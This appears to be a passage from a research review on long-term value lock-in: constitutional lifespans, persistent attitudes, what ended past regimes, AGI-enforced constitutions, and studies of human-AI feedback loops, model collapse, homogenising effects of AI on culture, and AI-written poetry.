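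Constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last longer. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), a report on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, only 14 of the 900 national constitutions enacted have lasted 100 years. Many of the others were enacted too recently to have lasted that long. Ginsburg and Melton credit the 200-year life of Norway's constitution mainly to its flexibility. Judges can also make a constitution more flexible by reinterpreting it. The US Supreme Court has adapted the vague eighteenth-century Constitution to modern life, even though the text doesn't explicitly give courts the power to review laws.

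These cases are poor precedents for value lock-in, because the documents lasted by allowing their requirements to change. An AGI-enforced constitution would have to keep its requirements fixed, through an enforcer that no leader could ignore. Paper constitutions have relied on judges, soldiers and citizens for enforcement, so their short lifespans don't show that an AGI enforcer would fail.

### Six centuries of antisemitism in German towns

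Attitudes can last much longer than constitutions. During the Black Death of 1348–50, many people blamed Jews for the plague, and mobs attacked them in many German towns. The 2011 version of *Persecution Perpetuated*, a study by the economists Voigtländer and Voth, notes that many other Jewish communities were spared. The study uses this difference as a sign of how antisemitic each town was in the Middle Ages and compares it with events nearly 600 years later.

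Towns that had pogroms during the plague had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. After 1933 they had higher deportation rates, more attacks on synagogues and more letters from residents to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Voigtländer and Voth report that neither political extremism nor a general tolerance of violence explains the pattern. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the idea that parents and neighbours passed antisemitism on and newcomers diluted it.

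A serious statistical objection to studies like this is that neighbouring towns are not independent pieces of evidence, because they resemble each other in religion, wealth, dialect and much else. If a study covers 300 towns that fall into 30 districts of ten nearly identical towns, it has only about 30 independent observations. A calculation that assumes 300 will make the margin of error about three times too small. A link between a medieval event and a modern one could then look overwhelming but be a coincidence between two regional patterns. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing towns that are close together, but they can't always rule it out.

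Critics also object that such studies skip the centuries in between. A town's pogrom in 1349 might predict its Nazi votes because of cultural transmission, with parents passing hatred to their children, or because some lasting feature of the town, such as its economy, caused both.

Even if the link is sound, it concerns only differences between towns. Attitudes in every town could have changed enormously, as long as the towns with pogroms stayed more antisemitic than the rest. The link is still evidence against the view that all cultural effects fade within a few generations, but it is much weaker than evidence that a society's values stayed the same for 600 years.

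### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal revolt. They don't claim the list is complete.

Foreign powers often end a regime by conquering it, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. But foreigners can also change a society by being richer or better armed. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, kept most foreigners out for over two centuries. Finnveden and colleagues, citing the geographer Jared Diamond, say Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns in this period. Farmers kept some to protect their crops, so the change was mainly military. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared a war with better-equipped outsiders.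 The shogunate fell in 1868.

AGI would not remove this cause by itself, because rival countries could all have it. Somebody would also have to unite the world, dominate it or find a lasting advantage for defenders. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that nobody will create one.

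The evidence on ageing seems contradictory. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would give the average dictator only about four more years.

Both can be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator has a 7% chance each year of being overthrown and a 3% chance of dying of old age. He would rule for about 10 years on average, or about 14 without ageing. But if he had cut the risk of overthrow to 1%, ending ageing would extend his average rule from 25 years to 100. Ending ageing would therefore matter most where rulers already faced little risk of overthrow, as in the regimes Caplan describes.

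Of the causes of change listed, ageing is the one AGI could remove most completely, though Sandberg's estimate suggests that removing it alone would achieve little.

New technology has changed values as well as governments. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. AGI would at first speed up this kind of change. Finnveden and colleagues expect the change to stop once every major technology has been invented. They add that new technology could stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help its opponents catch up. This seems right about opponents, but an invention could also change what the coalition's own members want, as printing changed what many Christian rulers believed. Stability would then depend on the coalition's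 safeguards against changes in its values.

Internal revolts can succeed because soldiers or police join the rebels or refuse to stop them, or because the rebels defeat a regime whose supporters stay loyal. A dominant institution with aligned AGI soldiers and police would face little risk of either, so if alignment works, AGI could remove internal revolt as a cause of change.

The constitutional data suggest a fifth cause, rulers breaking their own rules. Vargas got rid of Brazil's constitution without a foreign army or a revolution. An AGI that obeyed the ruler would make this easier, because no judge or general could refuse to go along. The AGI would protect the constitution only if its makers had put it beyond the ruler's control, and founders who expect to rule may not want that.

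### Whether the past is a guide

Sceptics about long-term influence see constant change in the past and expect the effects of our actions to fade too. If every constitution had a half-life of 19 years regardless of age, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 7 million billion. That estimate is too low even for ordinary constitutions, because Elkins and colleagues found that the risk of a constitution ending tends to fall as it ages. But the calculation suggests that an AGI-enforced constitution would have almost no chance of lasting a million years if it belongs in the same class as the others.

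MacAskill compares civilisation to a ball on a spinning roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. In his view, civilisation has kept changing because people die, can't determine the next generation's values, can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, and face constant surprises from nature, technology and rivals. Technology could remove most of these causes, and the past rate of change would then be a poor guide to the future.

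So far there is little sign that political change is slowing. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and only 12 years since, though Elkins and colleagues warn that the drop may reflect differences in which countries wrote them and under what conditions. This doesn't refute MacAskill, who doesn't claim that the slowdown has begun, but it means that his case has to rest on what AGI will be able to do.

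Historians can test part of that case. For example, if foreign contact causes change, isolated societies should change more slowly. Tokugawa Japan and the German towns with little trade or immigration both fit this prediction, although they aren't a random sample. The same approach could show how much each of the other causes has mattered, but not what would happen if all the causes stopped at once, because that has never happened.

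The evidence that losses can last is clearer. MacAskill describes how the Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared across Europe. A lost sect or poem may be impossible to recover, however much the rest of society changes. It is harder to show that such a loss makes the long-run future predictably better or worse, as MacAskill's idea of persistent path-dependence requires, because other beliefs may take the place of those lost.

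We could not settle the dispute over millions of years even if we had an institution that had lasted the roughly 5,000 years since people began to write. If its yearly risk of ending were 1 in 10,000, it would have had a 61% chance of surviving this long. If the risk were 1 in 10 million, its survival would have been almost certain. Its survival would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower risk. But its chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero at the higher risk and about 90% at the lower one.

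## Mathematical models of feedback between people and AI

Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and what those people write next helps train later models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in recommender systems, where suggestions shape people's interests, which in turn shape later suggestions. Newspapers have long influenced their readers and adapted to them, but a chatbot can learn from millions of people and answer each of them separately. There is no long historical record of anything like this, so researchers have turned to mathematical models.

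Most of these models predict that ideas will become less varied. According to the argument that culture could stop depending on people, culture will change quickly and away from human interests.

### How a group can become sure of a wrong answer

Suppose 100 farmers want to know how much water a new crop needs. Every season, each farmer runs a small test and asks a chatbot trained on what all the farmers currently believe. A farmer becomes more confident when the chatbot's answer matches her belief, because she treats it as independent evidence. But her own tests helped produce that answer, so she has counted them twice. The chatbot is then trained on her more confident belief, and its answers make the other farmers more confident too.

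Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this into a formal model. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate a fixed quantity, μ. In each round, every one of these *N* agents takes a measurement with a random error of variance σ². An agent's confidence is its precision, the reciprocal of the variance of its estimate, so after *t* rounds its own measurements give it a precision of *t*/σ². It then adds what it hears from others. If *p* lists the precisions from the agents' own measurements and *q* lists their total precisions,

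$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t$$

The matrix *W* gives how much each agent trusts each other agent. Zero means the agent ignores the other's belief, and one means it gives that belief the same weight as its own. The AI trusts each person to degree λ₁, each person trusts the AI to degree λ₂, and the people don't talk to each other.

When the AI broadcasts its belief, *N* − 1 people each add its confidence to their own, scaled by λ₂, and the AI later adds theirs to its own, scaled by λ₁. Each round trip therefore multiplies the original confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the echo fades and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially. The evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time, so new measurements soon count for almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true value. (As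 printed, the theorem refers to the agents' private averages, which always converge on the truth, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs.)

With 100 people, the product passes 1 once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, though they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. This qualification matters because the AI in the model adds up its users' confidence, so a million people who are each slightly sure can make it almost certain. If it averaged their views instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI's belief more than their own.

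The theorem also does not give the size of the group's error. If the product is 1.1, the model's equations imply that the group ends up about as accurate as if it had stopped after 42 rounds of measurements. With 100 people measuring independently, its answer would typically be off by only about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that the group can no longer learn. If the climate changed and the crop began to need more water, the farmers would keep running tests but still believe the old answer.

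All this assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, or AI systems with their own sources of evidence, would work against lock-in. They doubt that giving each user a personalised AI would help, since it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a related model and reach conclusions more favourable to smaller systems. They find that AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. They also find that an AI that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't reliably help them, however its makers weight the training data.

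### Simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert that knew only what the group believed. In each round, the agents consulted the expert and updated their opinions. A larger model then scored the opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On every topic, the group converged on a score near 0.1 or 0.9.

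The extreme results may come partly from the instructions. The expert had to choose one of the existing opinions, and the agents had to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. When agents mostly copy existing opinions, some opinions will disappear by chance, and a ban on hedging will tend to move agents away from the middle of the scale. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, so they could not discover that they were wrong.

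### A year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop outside a simulation by analysing WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They used language models to extract some 5.4 million concepts and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. "Lent" and "Ramadan" might meet on a small branch about fasting, while "Lent" and "tax evasion" might meet only near the trunk. The more often random pairs meet near the trunk, the more diverse the conversations are. The main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

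Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. If training on users' messages narrows what users write next, diversity should start to fall faster at each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates. Results on other measures were mostly similar, though they were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 version. Qiu and colleagues also analysed the heaviest users individually, 181 of them on the main measure. Diversity was lower after updates in all six versions of this analysis, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

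The timing suggests that something about the updates changed what people typed. It is much weaker evidence that training on users' messages caused the change, because a new version can also differ in ability, style and what it refuses to discuss. If the new version refused more questions about religion, for instance, people might stop asking them. The measured diversity would then fall even if nobody's beliefs had changed and the model had learned nothing from its users. Three dates are also a very small sample, and something else that happened around then, such as a change to the site, could have changed the trend. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

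WildChat's users may not be typical either. Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection bias, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) says that users opted in through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also found that individuals mostly keep their habits while the user population changes. A fall in overall diversity could therefore reflect a change in who uses WildChat, so the analysis of individual users matters even though its results are weaker.

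Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, a company could give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical model without this training. If diversity fell only in the first group, this training would be the likely cause.

### Learning from generated data

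The second loop runs mainly between models. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

Suppose the lengths of songs follow a normal distribution with an average of four minutes and a standard deviation of one minute. An AI fits a normal distribution to the lengths of 100 songs and generates 100 new songs from it. A second AI learns only from those 100, a third only from the second's, and so on. Each AI measures the spread of its songs around their own average, which always fits them slightly better than the true average does. It therefore underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After *g* generations, the expected variance is

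$$E[\sigma_g^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^g\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of its original value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 36 seconds. If the average length stayed at four minutes, the share of songs longer than six minutes would fall from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 2,000. But the average also drifts, typically by about 48 seconds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise the expected variance, and a typical run keeps only about 13% of the original.

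Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 songs per generation, about 99% of the variance would remain after 100 generations. But even large samples miss rare things, as *A Tale of Tails* (2024) explains. If one song in a million uses a particular tuning, a sample of 100,000 songs has about a 90% chance of containing none. A model that learns only from a sample without the tuning can't pass it on. Developers make the loss of rare things worse when they restrict a model to its most likely outputs.

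In the experiments that gave model collapse its name, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model repeatedly on its own output. The work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first models continued with muddled claims about architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

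The result depends on discarding the earlier data. Suppose each AI learns from the original 100 songs and from everything generated since. The expected loss of variance in generation *g* is then 1/(100*g*²) instead of 1/100, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. These losses add up to less than 2% of the original variance, however many generations follow. The same mathematics explains why Sandberg and Armstrong's archive has a chance of lasting forever. Peterson cites a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that adding real data can preserve the original distribution under some conditions. He also cites an experiment in which small amounts of generated data damaged an image model, which then had difficulty recovering even after training on real images.

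Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition. It reports earlier findings that larger models and datasets can worsen collapse, and argues that a variety of models reduces it.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates chatbots that retrieve documents they wrote themselves, and finds that their answers become less varied even without retraining. Keeping the original training data therefore doesn't protect chatbots that search the web while they answer. People can contribute to this loss of variety. If many journalists ask a chatbot for the best films ever made and write articles from its list, other chatbots may retrieve these articles as if they were independent opinions. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't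 flag the articles, because people wrote them.

Old data also can't show what changed later. A model that kept every song from before 2020 could preserve their variety perfectly and still contain no information about how musical taste had changed by 2040. It could learn about those changes only if people kept making songs and writing about them.

### Who stops looking for rare knowledge

Peterson asks when people would stop doing such work. In his model, 25 people repeatedly choose between learning in a traditional way, such as reading in an archive, learning from a cheaper AI, and not learning at all. He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional learning can yield an idea from anywhere in the distribution, while the AI supplies only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Public belief is an estimate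 of this distribution based on the latest 100 ideas that people have found. People profit from an idea to the extent that it improves this estimate.

As AI gets cheaper, the people who expect the least from new knowledge give up the archive first. Suppose the archive costs 10 to use. If the AI costs 8, the archive is worth choosing only for people who expect it to yield at least 2 more than the AI. If the AI costs 5, they must expect at least 5 more. Peterson lets expected returns vary between people, so they don't all switch at the same price. With the spread he uses, if half the population chose the archive when the AI was 20% cheaper, then, other things equal, about 92% would choose it when the AI was 10% cheaper and only 3% when it was 50% cheaper.

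Other things do change, because rare ideas become more valuable as people neglect them. If people notice this quickly, some return to the archive. In Peterson's main simulation, enough of them failed to return that public knowledge still suffered. He measures its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. (He describes the last distance as 3.2 times the first, but his own figures make it about 4.4 times.)

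The damage grows over time only if each generation assumes that the knowledge it inherits is the whole range of knowledge. Without this assumption, the public still loses some rare ideas, but the loss doesn't grow. The damage also depends on how much the AI leaves out, and is minimal if the AI's range extends to two standard deviations from the mean.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model in which collapse depends on the accuracy of AI advice rather than its price. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a farmer who tests her soil learns when to plant, and her results add a little to what the district knows about soils. If an AI tells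 her when to plant, she is better off for now but has less reason to run the tests, so the district learns less.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As AI advice becomes more accurate, more starting points lead to the outcome with none. If people readily reduce their effort when they get good advice, then above some level of accuracy every starting point leads there. Moderately accurate advice can therefore leave people better off than very accurate advice, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether regulators should deliberately make AI advice less precise. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model. If AI systems can generate useful new data themselves, some general knowledge survives even in the worse outcome.

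A great deal depends on how much people reduce their effort, which is hard to infer from current usage. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but considers the evidence partial and catastrophe avoidable. The decline doesn't measure how much programmers still learn elsewhere. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. She argues that including older people who learned without AI and could teach younger ones would change the main results.

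People can also check what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may not make a population better off, because fewer people find out anything new. The paradox remained when the simulations included an AI that learned from the population's average, but it disappeared when people who had copied a bad answer from the AI then learned for themselves.

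That remedy requires people to be able to tell when an answer is bad. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) considers markets in which buyers can't distinguish work based on long human learning from AI output. Buyers won't pay extra for the human work, so its producers leave, and later models then have less of it to learn from. In this way a loss of human knowledge could make model collapse more likely.

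### Narrowing or runaway change

| Model | What causes narrowing | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | People and AI count the same evidence repeatedly | Low trust, or correction for shared evidence |
| Model collapse | Each model learns only from a sample of the previous one's output | Keeping the original data |
| Peterson | AI answers are cheap and leave out rare ideas | People who notice what rare ideas are worth |
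| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Accurate advice replaces human effort | Better pooling of human knowledge |

The basic versions of these models give AI little or no ability to produce anything new. That is a strong assumption, since AlphaGo found moves that people had not considered. The argument about runaway change assumes that AI systems keep producing new variants and that the ones that spread are those that suit AI systems.

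A simple model, with invented numbers, can include both possibilities. Let *V* be the variety among songs, and let *x* be how far the average song has moved towards what suits AI systems and away from what suits people. In each generation a share *c* of the variety disappears and an amount *m* of new variety appears. Selection of strength *b* moves the average:

$$V_{t+1}=(1-c)V_t+m,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+bV_t$$

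The second equation works like plant breeding, where a breeder can change a crop only if the plants differ from each other. In this example, variety starts at 1, with *c* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1. If no new variety appears, songs become more alike until no alternatives remain to select from, so *x* never exceeds 10. If *m* is 0.01, variety stays constant and *x* reaches 100 after 1,000 generations. If *m* is 0.03, variety and the speed of change both eventually triple.

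Which of the two predictions holds depends first on whether new variety replaces what the loop removes. If it does, the outcome then depends on who selects the songs. If people do, *b* may be negative, and songs would move towards human tastes. The time between generations also matters, because a thousand rounds of selection could take centuries if people wrote and judged the songs, but perhaps only days if AI systems did both.

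A culture can narrow and change rapidly at the same time. All the songs in one year could sound alike yet differ completely from the previous year's. In the song-length example, the average wandered while the variety shrank, which is a mild form of this. Researchers would need to measure both the differences within each year and the shift from one year to the next, because a fall in diversity like the one in WildChat can't show which way a culture is moving.

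Guilbeault and colleagues give a reason to distrust long-range forecasts of either kind. They argue that as AI lets people describe a culture more precisely, predictions of its future become less reliable, because people also use AI to change it. For example, a record company that used a model to predict next year's songs might release them this year.

### Why decades of narrowing need not be permanent

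Qiu and colleagues define lock-in formally as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In their equations, a group past the threshold never recovers, but this holds only if the feedback loop continues. They extend the theorem to trust that varies, if it changes slowly and the product stays above 1. Over long periods, a scandal, a war or a new technology could break these conditions. If the chance of this were 5% per decade, the loop would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

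Lost ideas can also come back. Peterson counts knowledge as lost in practice when nobody thinks it worth looking up, even if the books survive. But a later generation may read those books or rediscover the idea. One of his examples of neglect is Aristarchus's proposal, in the third century BC, that the Earth moves round the Sun. Copernicus published the same idea about 1,800 years later.

Simulations that cover more time don't remove this difficulty. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models trained on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first to represent people of those times. In one task, an AI learns from these simulated people while influencing them, and the researchers check whether their values still develop as they did in history. Each step represents a century, so the simulation has at most nine steps. The scoring also treats the values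 of later centuries as progress.

Even a temporary narrowing of ideas could have permanent effects if something else locked in values during that time. Suppose chatbots had narrowed people's political ideas by the time a group of founders wrote a constitution for an AGI to enforce. The founders might never consider some options people had discussed thirty years earlier. The AGI would go on enforcing the constitution even if the feedback loop broke down soon afterwards.

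## Experiments on culture made or passed on by AI

The mathematical models depend on assumptions about how machines copy, create and select culture. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions by having AI systems pass a text from one to the next, supply ideas for stories, and argue with people about politics.

### An angry comment after fifty retellings

In a transmission chain, each participant reproduces what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study how people distort stories. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with language models instead of people.

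The experiment started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. A model received a text and an instruction to rephrase it, to write something new inspired by it, or to continue it. Another copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. Running each combination of the 20 texts, six models and three instructions five times produced 1,800 chains.

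One chain began with a Vietnam veteran's comment to someone who had sneered at his combat record, whom he called an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". GPT-3.5 continued the text 50 times, and the last continuation was a tribute to a dead friend whose kindness would live on in everyone's hearts. When the model was told to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended in a short essay on authentic relationships. Rephrasing kept much more of the original. In the final version, the writer still broke off the friendship over the same accusations, but without the insults.

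The tribute illustrates an attractor, a form that repeated copying tends to lead to from many different starting points. Perez and colleagues define attractors for properties that software can score, such as positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. They compare each chain's initial score, *x*₀, with its score after 50 steps, and fit a straight line:

$$x_{50}=I+s\,x_0$$

If the same rule holds for every further 50 steps and *s* is between −1 and 1, the scores approach

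$$x^*=\frac{I}{1-s}$$

This value is the attractor's position, and 1 − *s* is its strength. In an invented example where *I* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2, the position is 0.75 and the strength is 0.8. An angry text that starts at −0.9 would score 0.42 after 50 steps and 0.68 after 100. A cheerful one that starts at 0.9 would score 0.78 and then 0.76. The gap between them would shrink from 1.8 to 0.07 over the 100 steps.

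Perez and colleagues found an attractor in this sense for every combination of model, instruction and property. The line can have a slope below 1 even if the chains end up in different places, so this result doesn't show that they converged. Even at a strength of 1, where a text's starting score doesn't help to predict its final one, the final scores could be widely scattered. With two of the Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so an average between them would describe few of the texts. Convergence was clearest for toxicity, a measure of rude or disrespectful language, which quickly fell to almost zero in nearly all chains.

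Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. To test whether freedom was the cause, Perez and colleagues asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom meant stronger attraction for every property except length. If a regime had its AI systems restate the constitution in fresh words each century, the text could drift as it does in a chain of rephrasings. This is a good reason to keep the original text and reload the founders' AGI instead. Songs and stories would probably drift further because they leave a model much more freedom.

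A model's first answer was also a poor predictor of how its chain would end. In one comparison, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. The main limitation is that these chains had no audience that could refuse to pass on a dull text or go back to a better version, as people do with jokes and songs. The models were also small or are now old.

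### Loops that end in lighthouses

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which makes pictures from text, to LLaVA, which describes pictures in words. Each description became the prompt for the next picture. They ran 100 varied starting prompts at each of seven levels of randomness, giving 700 loops of 100 rounds each.

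One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. Later rounds showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. After about 20 rounds, the amount of change from one description to the next levelled off. Software sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". With more randomness, the loops moved slightly further from their starting points but still ended at much the same motifs.

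The figure of 12 groups is only a rough description. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each level of randomness separately, they found more groups among 100 loops than among all 700. Some groups are also broad, such as one for landscapes and animals in dramatic light. LLaVA's instructions may also have contributed. They were to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" and at most 50 words, which probably favours dramatic scenes over ordinary ones.

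The loops also settled on stock images when Hintze and colleagues tried 16 pairings of four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator only 0.2%. An earlier experiment, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found loops that fell into repeating cycles. In loops that started with a toilet, fewer than 40% of the pictures from the tenth round on still showed one. Fire hydrants disappeared similarly, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures were mostly very similar from the second round on.

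A few longer runs suggest that even a stable motif may not be permanent. Hintze told Scimex (*Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*) that loops of 1,000 rounds became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. This resembles the society in MacAskill's essay that keeps changing within a narrow range.

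Human chains narrow as well. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned how two quantities were related from the answers of the person before them. Whatever the original relationship was, the chains drifted towards one in which both quantities rise together in a straight line. They also cite studies in which people communicated through drawings. The drawings became simpler when people only passed them on, but stayed varied when people could respond to each other. Since the picture task had no human chains, we can't tell from the lighthouses whether machines narrow culture more than people would.

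### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

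Writers with access to five ideas got ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant how suitable and publishable a story was. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test beforehand, gained the most. Readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written when they had access to five ideas, which put them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Writers offered ideas didn't rate their own stories any higher.

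To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used software that turns each story into a list of numbers representing its content. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories by people working alone scored about 90.0. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on the full scale, but the scores of the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points. The stories probably became more alike because writers stuck close to GPT-4's suggestions.

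Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. The experiment covers only part of that dilemma. Its writers were not professionals, wrote very short stories, and never saw one another's work. In a real market, a writer whose stories looked like everyone else's might lose readers and try something different.

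Anderson and colleagues also found that people using ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). But in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a modified replication of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI systems playing a variety of characters supplied the ideas. Stories by writers with access to one of these ideas scored 0.49 points lower for similarity, and stories by writers with access to five scored 0.36 points lower.

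Neither difference was statistically significant, and the experiment had only 97 stories. Even so, its reported p-values imply that the data are hard to reconcile with increases of more than about 0.45 points with one idea or 0.6 with five, and both of Doshi and Hauser's increases were larger. But no group in the replication received ideas from an AI without personas, so the difference between the two studies' results could be due to the personas or to something else, such as the choice of writers.

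### Whether prompts and mixtures restore variety

If personas work, the narrowing comes partly from how people use the models, and users could easily correct it. Simpler remedies have worked less well. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories people had written for a Reddit forum, using human judges and three automatic methods to assess how similar the plots were. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. A frontier model's typical story was close to many individual human stories, but its stories as a group had less range than those of a group of human authors. Prompts telling the models what to avoid made little difference, and neither did changing the amount of randomness.

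*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports more encouraging results. When models continued a story several times from the same point, most produced varied continuations, but Gemini 3 Flash converged in 70% of cases at the third paragraph, and two other Gemini models did so in 50%. Both findings can be true, because a model can finish a story in several ways and still produce a narrower range of stories than a thousand human writers.

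Using several models might keep culture more varied if each has its own habits. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 made three pictures of marriage and repeated the same rings and hearts, and its pictures of freedom kept showing open arms or released birds. Other models found different ways to show both ideas. Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in the same chain. The chain's attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. Mixing models this way would change where a culture ended up but would not necessarily make it more varied. A hundred chains that all alternate the same two models could be as uniform as a hundred chains that use one model. Separate groups of chains, each with its own model, would probably preserve more variety.

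### Poems with and without an AI label

Machine-made works could also spread because people prefer them. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in that poet's style. Participants correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a poem only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they often took the machine's poems for human work. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and generally gave the machine's poems higher scores.

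Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were simpler. Their participants were not experts and read each poem briefly, but a difficult poem by T. S. Eliot may need several readings. The result therefore reflects first impressions, which matter a great deal when people scroll through a feed but much less in a classroom.

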